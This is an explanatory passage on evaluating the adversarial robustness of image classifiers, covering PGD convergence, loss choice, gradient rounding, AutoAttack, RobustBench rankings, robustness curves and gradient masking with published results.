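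Even 200 steps were not enough for every image. Huang and colleagues continued the attack to 500 steps on five of the networks. In the most vulnerable group of images, the extra steps succeeded on 27.9% of those that had withstood the first 200.

### The 2017 tests

Such checks follow the example of Mądry and colleagues, who attacked the same network with increasing effort. The table gives their results for an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3.

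| Attack | Steps | Starts per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

FGSM alone would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 6.3 points. Increasing the number of starts from one to twenty lowered the 40-step accuracy more than increasing the number of steps from 40 to 100 did. With twenty starts, the extra 60 steps still lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, to 89.3%. By the doubling test, the attack had not quite converged, and more computation might have lowered accuracy further.

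On CIFAR-10, a smaller network trained on FGSM examples scored 87.4% on clean images and 90.9% against FGSM, a one-step attack, but 0.0% against seven-step PGD. The FGSM score was suspicious even without the PGD result, because true robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of changes, which the network can learn to recognise. FGSM computes each change from the correct label, so the pattern it adds can carry information about that label. A network that learns to recognise this pattern may classify the altered image more easily than the original, an effect known as label leaking.

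Their transfer tests support the explanation. The FGSM-trained network scored 90.7% on FGSM examples built on a second FGSM-trained network, but only 64.2% on those built on a network with standard training and 60.9% on those built on a PGD-trained network. It had learned the patterns typical of FGSM-trained networks, which gave it little protection against other changes of the same size.

### One hundred thousand starts

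PGD can stop at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but may be lower than elsewhere within the perturbation budget. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss levelled off, using networks with standard training and networks with adversarial training.

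The attacks ended at points about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the directions from the original image to these points were nearly at right angles to each other. Yet for each image and network, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, and that a network robust to PGD would resist all such attacks.

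They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist. If such a maximum attracted one random start in 10,000, then 100,000 starts would almost certainly find it. If it attracted only one in a million, that many starts would miss it about nine times in ten. The experiment also covered only ten images and a few networks. Small differences in loss can change the label of an image that is close to being misclassified, which may be why twenty starts lowered the MNIST accuracy from 91.8% to 89.3% even though the losses were similar.

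The attack also tried to maximize the same function, the cross-entropy loss, from all 100,000 starts. If a high loss does not always mean a wrong label, adding more starts cannot fix that mismatch.

### When a higher loss is not a wrong label

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct category. Maximising the loss minimises p, but the predicted label is wrong only if some other category has a higher probability. With ten categories, the predicted label must be right if p is above 50% (a loss below 0.69) and wrong if p is below 10% (a loss above 2.30). Between those values, it could be either.

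Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example from CIFAR-10, with two altered versions of one image at a budget of 8/255.

| | Failed attack | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct category | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Highest probability of a wrong category | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Highest wrong score minus correct score | −0.402 | 0.503 |

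The failed attack has the higher loss because it took more probability from the correct category, but it failed because it spread that probability over many others. The last row is a margin loss, which is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses a loss of this kind.

A margin loss matches the attack's goal better than cross-entropy does, but it is not always easier to maximize, because it uses only two class scores at a time and the highest-scoring wrong class can change during the attack. Liu and colleagues compared the two on a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. PGD with cross-entropy succeeded where the Carlini–Wagner attack failed on 1.84% of test images, and the reverse was true on 1.57%, so running both attacks is better than choosing one.

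Their own attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), works in stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the correct category. Each later stage also lowers one of the other leading probabilities, first the second-largest, then the third-largest and so on, so that probability collects in a single wrong category. Each stage starts where the previous one ended. A 500-step attack runs a cycle of five 25-step stages four times.

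The next table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-34 network misclassified after each attack at 8/255. MART, HAT and LOAT are variants of adversarial training.

| Attack | Adversarial training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 500 steps | 56.55% | 48.47% | 46.91% | 45.10% |
| Carlini–Wagner, 500 steps | 56.28% | 53.70% | 50.63% | 49.28% |
| Auto-PGD, 10 runs of 50 steps | 57.28% | 49.37% | 47.66% | 45.96% |
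| SDM, 500 steps | 58.79% | 54.43% | 52.92% | 51.04% |
| AutoAttack | 58.70% | 55.10% | 53.24% | 51.39% |

SDM beat PGD by 2.2 points on the network with ordinary adversarial training and by about six on each of the other three. On those three, the Carlini–Wagner attack already achieved most of the gain, which suggests that much of PGD's weakness there comes from the choice of loss. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM was on average 0.25 points behind AutoAttack but used only 15–20% of the computation. Replacing Auto-PGD with SDM within AutoAttack raised the average success rate by 0.41 points.

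SDM's advantage did not hold at CIFAR-10 perturbation budgets of 16/255 and above, where Auto-PGD was slightly ahead. Liu and colleagues also chose SDM's settings partly by testing them on networks that they later used in the comparison.

A convergence check is not enough, as one of the tuning results for SDM shows. With ten steps, SDM caused errors on 56.87% of images for the network with ordinary adversarial training, slightly more than PGD did with 500. An evaluator who plotted PGD's success against its steps would have seen the curve flatten and could have concluded that the attack was finished. PGD had nearly finished maximising cross-entropy, but there were more adversarial examples to find.

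### When the gradient rounds to zero

Even with a suitable loss, the computer may calculate its gradient badly. If z_i is the network's score for category i, p_i is that category's probability and y is the correct category, the gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y)$$

When a network is very confident, it gives every wrong class a tiny probability, which makes the gradient tiny. FGSM and PGD under ℓ∞ use only the gradient's signs, so its small size alone would not harm them. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the harm comes from rounding.

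Suppose the correct category's score leads its only serious rival by 20. The rival's probability is then about 0.000000002. Computers usually store these numbers in 32 bits, and 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the program rounds the correct category's probability to exactly 1. The part of the gradient that should lower the correct score is proportional to 1 minus that probability, so it becomes zero. Only the part that raises the rival's score remains, which distorts the attack's direction. If the lead exceeds about 103, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, the whole gradient vanishes and PGD stops moving. Yu and colleagues put this second limit at about 17 for 16-bit numbers and 744 for 64-bit ones.

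Their remedy is to divide all the scores by the gap between the highest and second-highest, and multiply them by a factor t, before calculating the loss. This leaves the label unchanged but keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1. An earlier version fixed t at 1, while the 2025 version recalculates it at every step to limit the worst rounding error. The two versions differed by at most about 0.2 points on the networks tested.

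The table compares accuracy under 100-step PGD with three losses to accuracy under AutoAttack, which used at least 4,900 steps. The first three rows are published CIFAR-10 defences tested at a perturbation size of 8/255. The last row is an MNIST network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues and tested at 0.3.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner margin | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
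|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovering Limits, largest network | 67.96% | 66.70% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| Neural Level Sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| MMA Training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 93.06% | 93.19% | 93.07% | 90.85% |

For Neural Level Sets, ordinary cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by at least 39 points, and rescaling removed almost all the error. Yu and colleagues attribute such gains to more accurate gradients. But rescaling also changes how much each rival category contributes to the gradient, which could help an attack even without rounding errors. Running the original loss with 64-bit numbers would help separate the two effects.

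Rescaling made almost no difference on the MNIST network. On MMA Training, the three losses gave results within 1.6 points of one another, but AutoAttack's result was more than seven points below the best of them. AutoAttack combines several losses with restarts and an attack that uses no gradients, so the table does not show which of these found the extra adversarial examples.

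## Standard attack suites, leaderboards and robustness curves

AutoAttack beats 100-step PGD for different reasons on different networks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced the suite, lists the accuracy that remains after each of its four attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the MMA method, most of the gain came from targeting each of the nine wrong categories in turn. Auto-PGD left 50.3% of labels correct when any wrong label counted as a success, but only 41.7% when it used these targets. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was the strongest of the four. An evaluator could not have known in advance which attack would work best on each network, so it makes sense to run several.

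### The four attacks in AutoAttack

| Attack | What it looks for | Uses gradients? | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Any wrong label within ε | Yes | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | A chosen wrong label within ε | Yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB | The smallest change that gives a chosen wrong label | Yes | 9 runs of 100 steps |
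| Square Attack | Any wrong label within ε | No | Up to 5,000 queries |

The evaluator supplies only the network, the images, the norm and the budget, because Croce and Hein fixed all the other settings. With ten categories, nine targets cover every wrong category. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targets are the nine wrong categories with the highest scores on the unaltered image.

FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) uses the gradients of the classifier's scores to approximate the boundary between two categories as flat, then moves the image towards a nearby point on that boundary. The result counts as a success if the change to the image is no larger than ε. The untargeted version needs gradients for every category at every step, which is impractical with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so AutoAttack uses the version that handles one rival category at a time.

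Square Attack changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps each change that brings the network's output scores closer to a misclassification. It needs only those scores, so it can still work when the gradients are useless.

### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off early at a loss that is not the highest available. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, which is wide enough to cross the whole allowed region, and halves it when progress slows. It checks progress at moments that depend on the total number of steps. In a 100-step run, the checks come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step size at a check if either of these conditions holds:

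- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last check, and the attack did not halve the step size then.

If the loss rose in 15 of the first 22 steps (68%), the attack halves the step size from 2ε to ε, returns to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Each move combines the new gradient step, with a weight of 0.75, and the previous move, with a weight of 0.25.

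A 1,000-step run therefore spends longer exploring with large steps than a 100-step run, so its loss rises more slowly at first and ends higher. An evaluator who wants to double the number of steps, as Carlini and colleagues advise, has to restart the attack with the new total rather than extend the shorter run.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients, and a fixed step of 2ε worked best on them. On average, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy only slightly more than the most successful single version of PGD, to 54.0% rather than 54.8%. Replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss in Auto-PGD lowered the average much further, to 48.5%.

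### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Multiplying all of a network's logits (its scores before softmax) by 1,000 changes none of its labels, so the network's true robust accuracy stays the same. But the gradient of the cross-entropy loss may then round to zero, which can make an attack that uses this loss fail. Croce and Hein designed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this problem.

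$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct category, and π₁ and π₃ are the categories with the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the fraction, because the constant cancels. Adding a constant to every score has no effect either, because the numerator and denominator are both differences between scores.

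If a correctly classified image's three highest scores are 8, 5 and 2, its DLR loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2), or −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by ten gives −(80 − 50)/(80 − 20), which is still −0.5. Cross-entropy over these three categories alone falls from 0.05 to about 0.0000000000001, which a program using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero.

The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is correct and positive only when it is wrong. It and the Carlini–Wagner loss are both margin losses, but only the Carlini–Wagner loss changes with the scale of the scores. In Croce and Hein's tests, the Carlini–Wagner loss was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than five points better.

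The targeted version replaces the highest wrong score with the score of the target category t:

$$\text{targeted DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The denominator has to change too. With the old one, if an attack on a correctly classified image targeted the third-ranked class, the same difference would appear in the numerator and denominator. The loss would then be −1 whatever the scores were, leaving no gradient to follow.

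### Why all four attacks must fail

As with repeated runs of PGD, one adversarial example from any attack is enough to show that an image is not robust. AutoAttack therefore runs its attacks in sequence and tries each one only on the images for which all earlier attacks failed.

The table shows the share of labels that remained correct for five of the networks Croce and Hein tested. Two come from Mądry and colleagues, one from a 2019 defence by Wang and Zhang, and two from 2020 defences by Pang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues.

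| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Targeted Auto-PGD, DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% | 66.9% |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
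| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

On the Pang network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy failed almost completely, although adversarial examples exist for every test image. On the Xiao network, FAB failed on every image. Running all four attacks can also fool a classifier on more images than any single attack does. On the Wang and Zhang network, the best single attack left 29.1% of labels correct, but the four together left 26.9% because they succeeded on different images.

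### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 classifiers without a random component, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published figure, which came from a 200-step attack with 180 restarts. Some papers had used only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of about a point but not one of 30.

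Targeted Auto-PGD was the most dependable attack in the suite. On its own, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for 45 of the 49 networks, and it was always less than 12 points behind the best attack. In their worst cases, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. Square Attack did better than the original tests on all nine MNIST networks but on only eight of the other 40.

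For classifiers that make random choices as they run, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each attack step and reported mean accuracy over five runs. The accuracy they measured was below the published figure in all nine cases, and by more than ten points in seven.

One MNIST network came with a proof that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96% correctly classified, so it overestimated the network's true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. Few networks have such a tight proven bound, so the error can't be measured this way for most leaderboard entries.

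Large gaps between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack still occur. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on single-step adversarial examples, as in FGSM training, but adjusted the norm of the step to each image's gradient. They meant to prevent the collapse in accuracy that FGSM-trained networks often suffer under longer attacks. At 8/255, accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD with ten restarts and 42.43% under AutoAttack. The two tests may have used different networks, since the clean accuracies reported with them are 81.67% and 79.81% respectively, but this two-point difference would not explain the nine-point gap under attack.

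The method's lead over N-FGSM, a noise-based variant that was its closest competitor under AutoAttack, also shrank, from 1.8 points under PGD to 0.8 under AutoAttack. Each method's AutoAttack results varied by about half a point between training runs. The main result still held under AutoAttack, where plain FGSM training scored 0.00% and the new method did not collapse.

### RobustBench

AutoAttack gives researchers a common test, and RobustBench uses it to rank networks. Croce and colleagues set up separate rankings for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images. Other rankings cover common corruptions such as fog, blur and JPEG compression. No attacker chooses these corruptions, so the score is an average over corruption types and strengths, not a worst case.

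To enter, a defence needs a public paper and must normally share its trained weights with the organisers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The attack rankings also exclude three kinds of classifier:

- Classifiers whose gradient with respect to the image is generally zero, for example because they round the pixel values. Gradient attacks get no direction from them.
- Classifiers with a random component. Their labels can change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy itself needs a different definition, and the noise weakens standard attacks.
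- Classifiers that solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. Calculating a gradient through that process is very expensive or impossible.

Croce and colleagues argue that such defences usually make attacks harder to run without making the classifier much more robust, and that no standard test works reliably on all of them. RobustBench's rules therefore exclude even the defences of this kind that do work. Croce and colleagues say they would relax the rules if a reliable test appeared.

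AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of a network that meets the rules, so the software displays a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. Square Attack uses only output scores and so has less information than the gradient attacks, which means its success suggests that the gradients are misleading. The Xiao network prompted this warning. Square Attack had lowered the network's accuracy by more than ten points, to 18.5%, and accuracy fell to 7.4% when Croce and colleagues ran the attack 30 times instead of once.

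The RobustBench organisers also accept lower scores from outside attacks, including adaptive attacks built for a particular defence. They describe these attacks on their website as complementary to AutoAttack and say they want the best known robust accuracy for each network. The corrections to the three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 were at most 0.06 points.

In May 2026, the list of downloadable networks that Croce and colleagues publish with their software had 76 entries for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues had the highest robust accuracy, 73.71%, and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The best robust accuracy was 59.53% among 2019 entries and 66.56% among 2021 entries. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a 2023 network by Wang and colleagues had the highest robust accuracy, 84.97%.

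Scores on ImageNet are lower, even with its smaller budget of 4/255. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten published ImageNet networks, using 1,000 images. The three best scored 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0%, too close to rank with so few images.

### The floor effect

The last entry on the CIFAR-10 list, a network with standard training, classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% under attack. Most undefended networks would score zero or nearly zero at this budget, so the test has a floor effect and cannot show which of them is easier to fool.

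Attack strength matters in studies that compare ordinary networks. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) assessed 326 ImageNet networks, many of them without adversarial training, on nine qualities including adversarial robustness. They measured accuracy under FGSM and under PGD, took the geometric mean (the square root of the product), and expressed it relative to clean accuracy. FGSM is the weaker attack and usually leaves more correct labels on an undefended network, which makes it easier to measure differences between such networks.

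But the geometric mean is unstable near zero. A network that scores 40% under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD has a mean of 2%. With 150 more correct labels on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, its PGD score would be 0.4% and its mean 4%, doubling its apparent robustness. Hesse and colleagues report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

Smaller budgets also reduce the floor effect, as they did for Lorenz and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 network. But a budget that distinguishes between undefended networks may be too small to distinguish between adversarially trained ones. Measuring the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image avoids having to choose a budget.

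### Minimum-norm attacks and robustness curves

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest change to an image that fools the classifier. One way to build such an attack is to run PGD with a varying perturbation budget. The attack shrinks the budget after each success and expands it after each failure, then returns the smallest successful change. Scionis and colleagues built an attack like this from Auto-PGD, estimating the starting budget from the gradient.

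Robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images for which d(x) is greater than ε, where d(x) is the size of the smallest change found that makes the network misclassify image x. Images that the network gets wrong without an attack have d(x) = 0. A single set of distances therefore gives the whole robustness curve, while a fixed-budget attack gives one point. Like any attack result, the curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

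The next table gives made-up ℓ∞ distances for two classifiers on the same ten images, in units of 1/255.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 | 22 |

At a budget of 8/255, A classifies seven of the ten images correctly and B classifies five. At 12/255, A gets none right and B still gets five. Their robustness curves cross between 9/255 and 10/255, so a leaderboard would rank A first at 8/255 and B first at 12/255.

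The robustness curves of real networks can also cross. Scionis and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with one trained against ℓ∞ changes alone. Under AutoAttack at the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the first network classified 58.9% of images correctly and the second 71.1%. At larger ℓ2 budgets, the first network was more accurate.

### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

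On one image, a minimum-norm attack may come close to the smallest change that makes the network misclassify it, while on another it may find a much larger change than necessary. AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, therefore compares each attack on every image with the smallest change that any attack in a pool found for that image. The curve drawn from the sizes of these smallest changes is the attack frontier, the lowest robustness curve that the pool can produce for that network.

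The Attack Optimality Index measures how close a single attack comes to the frontier, using areas under the curves:

$$\text{AOI}=\frac{a\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_{\text{attack}}}{a\,\varepsilon_{\min}-S_{\text{frontier}}}$$

Here a is clean accuracy, ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and S is the area under a curve from zero to ε_min. An attack that finds no adversarial examples leaves the curve flat at clean accuracy and scores 0. An attack that matches the frontier scores 1, usually written as 100%.

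Suppose classifier A's distances in the example form its frontier. A's clean accuracy is 0.9 and its frontier reaches zero at 12, so the full rectangle has an area of 10.8. The area under the frontier is 7.9, which is the average of the ten distances. Suppose a weaker attack matches the frontier on every image except the second, where it finds a change of 7 instead of 2. The area under the attack's curve is 8.4, so its index is (10.8 − 8.4)/(10.8 − 7.9), or 83%.

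AttackBench tests each attack alone and allows each the same number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network). Scionis and colleagues point out that attacks can do better in combination, and that some need few queries. In their ℓ1 tests, one attack was worth running for only 100 of its 1,000 permitted queries.

They therefore built combinations from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks, including versions with random restarts and with target categories. The program starts with no attacks. At each stage it compares every way of adding an attack or giving an existing one more queries, and picks the one that raises the average index most per extra query. It stops when it reaches the total query budget or when no option raises the index. They saved the combinations at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each contains the one before, so an evaluator can start with the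 smallest and extend it later.

### Results on 13 held-out networks

Scionis and colleagues used 30 adversarially robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each test. They chose the attack combinations on 17 networks and compared them with AutoAttack on the other 13. The average index differed by less than 0.4 points between the two groups, so the choice of attacks carried over well to new networks.

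The last two columns of the table count the held-out networks on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | AutoAttack, average index | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries | Whole curve | Standard budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

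At the standard budgets, the 12,000-query combination improved on AutoAttack most clearly under ℓ2, where it left accuracy 1.5 points lower on average and up to 4.8 points lower on one ImageNet network. Under ℓ1 the average gain was 0.6 points. Under ℓ∞, which most published work uses, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points. For ℓ0, which AutoAttack does not cover, the combination's index was between 98.1% and 99.8% on every held-out network.

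The comparison of whole curves is somewhat biased towards the new method. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, they are too high and AutoAttack's index is too low. The comparison at the standard budgets avoids this problem, and it supports the ℓ2 result but not an advantage under ℓ∞.

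The amount of computation is easier to control with the new method. AutoAttack stops working on an image once it succeeds, so it used as few as 192 queries per image on a weak network under ℓ∞ and as many as 6,691 on a strong one. Those counts cover a single perturbation budget, and a robustness curve requires runs at several.

Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new defence with an established one. Because more queries can only lower a robustness curve, the evaluator can stop and reject the new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established one's after 12,000. In their example, this ruled out one CIFAR-10 network with a third of the queries. They conclude that the rejected network is less robust at every budget, but that does not strictly follow, because the established network's curve is also only an upper bound and a better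 attack might lower it below the other.

### Ranking defences without choosing a budget

Scionis and colleagues rank networks by their whole robustness curves, which they compare with a defence frontier. For each image, the frontier uses the largest distance that any network in the group achieved under the combined attack, so it is the curve of an imaginary network that matches the best real one on every image. A network's Defense Optimality Index (DOI) is the area under its curve divided by the area under the frontier.

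For the two made-up classifiers, the largest distance for each image averages 10.9 over the ten images. Classifier A's average distance is 7.9 and B's is 10.0, so their DOIs are 72% and 92%. B scores much higher, although A does at least as well at every budget up to 9/255.

The division does not affect the networks' order. Every curve reaches zero no later than the defence frontier does, so the area under each curve is that network's average distance, and the DOI ranks networks by this average. Adding a stronger network to the group would lower the other networks' DOIs but not change their order.

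Averages help with the floor effect. Three of the CIFAR-10 networks scored 0.0% under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but their ℓ∞ DOIs were 1.3%, 10.3% and 13.5%. On average, two of them needed changes roughly eight to ten times as large as the third did.

The rankings also differed sharply between norms. A network by Gowal and colleagues, trained against ℓ∞ changes, had the highest ℓ∞ DOI of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, at 87.7%. It came 16th under ℓ2, 14th under ℓ1 and 13th under ℓ0. A network trained against ℓ0 changes came first under ℓ0 and 18th under the other three norms. On ImageNet, three networks by Singh and colleagues ranked near the top under all four norms.

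Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks using AutoAttack at ten budgets to see how much the ranking depends on the budget. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks, 17 moved by five places or more under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two places under ℓ∞.

These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary leaderboard. Only four of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks were trained specifically against ℓ2 changes, whereas RobustBench compares networks under the norm they were trained for. The ranking at a very small budget is also close to a ranking by clean accuracy. At a very large budget, most networks have near-zero accuracy, so a few images can change the order. Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget.

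### When one budget is the better choice

A test at a fixed budget is the right one for a claim about that budget. It is also better when larger changes don't matter, for instance because a person would notice them and discard the image. In that case, classifier A is a better choice than classifier B, even though A has a lower DOI.

The DOI gives equal weight to every budget up to the end of the defence frontier, so evaluators don't have to choose one. Equal weighting is still a choice, because it gives credit for resisting changes that may be plainly visible or may alter what the image shows. Scionis and colleagues accept that a single average doesn't show where on the curve a network is strong, and advise evaluators to look at the part that matters for their purpose.

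At the standard ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack gave a lower and therefore more accurate figure than the 12,000-query combination on eight of the 13 held-out networks, with far fewer queries. Its results can also be compared directly with those of the many networks already on RobustBench. The curve is most useful when the relevant budget is unknown, or when a defence may have been tuned to do well at the standard one.

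### What a pool of known attacks can miss

An Attack Optimality Index of 100% means that an attack matched the best result in its pool. It doesn't measure how far that result is from the smallest change that would fool the network. If every attack in the pool fails for the same reason, their best result overestimates the network's robustness, and each attack can still score close to 100%.

The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* could produce this error because all seven of its attacks use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot fairly test defences that mask their gradients, and suggest adding black-box attacks. For the Xiao network, the error could exceed 20 percentage points. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks together left more than 28% of the network's labels correct, and a frontier built from them would have reported that figure as its robust accuracy. Thirty runs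 of Square Attack lowered it to 7.4%.

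## Finding out whether a high score is false

The Xiao network's gradients pointed all three gradient attacks in AutoAttack in the wrong direction, so the network looked far more robust than it was. Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget, but the gradient does not lead an attack to them. An evaluator who gets a high score therefore has to check whether the network is robust or the attack failed.

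### How gradients become useless

Suppose a classifier takes a single grey value and rounds it to the nearest tenth. It then subtracts 0.55 and labels the image "dog" if the result is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The original value is 0.52, and the attacker may change it by at most 0.04.

A slight change to 0.52 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD doesn't change the input. But 0.56 is within the budget and rounds to 0.6, which makes the label "dog". To find it, the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The table shows two steps of 0.02 with this method.

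| | x | Rounded value | Score | Label | True gradient | Gradient ignoring the rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.52 | 0.5 | −0.05 | Cat | 0 | 1 |
| Step 1 | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.05 | Cat | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | +0.05 | Dog | 0 | 1 |

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The program runs the real defence to get the label, and uses a smooth approximation of the step that has no useful gradient only when it calculates the gradient. They used it against thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a slight change usually alters none of the digits. At a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the defended classifier labelled 50% of CIFAR-10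 images correctly under Buckman and colleagues' own attack and 0% under BPDA.

Randomness also hides useful gradients. Xie and colleagues resized each image to a random size and added random padding before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one random choice may not help with the next. An attacker can use Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random choices at every step. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, although Xie and colleagues had dismissed an attack over so many choices as computationally impossible.

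A very long computation causes a different problem, because its gradient is a product of factors, one for each stage. If each factor were 0.9, the product after 1,000 stages would be about 10⁻⁴⁶, which a program using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. If each were 1.1, the product would be too large for the program to store. PixelDefend, a defence by Song and colleagues, uses a generative model to rebuild each image one pixel at a time before classifying it. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and thought that nobody could attack the whole system at once. BPDA avoided the long calculation and lowered accuracy to 9%.

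Very confident networks also mask their gradients, because the program rounds their probabilities to 0 or 1. In the Pang network, the highest score was typically near 0 and all the others near −200. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) divided the scores by a large constant, but this lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. The network turns an image into a list of features and picks the category whose fixed reference point is nearest, so they then used an attack that moved the features directly towards each wrong reference point. This left less than 0.5% of labels correct.

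Training a network on a weak attack can unintentionally cause gradient masking, as it has in networks trained on FGSM examples.

### Five warning signs

Carlini and colleagues and Athalye and colleagues list results that should not occur if an attack is working properly.

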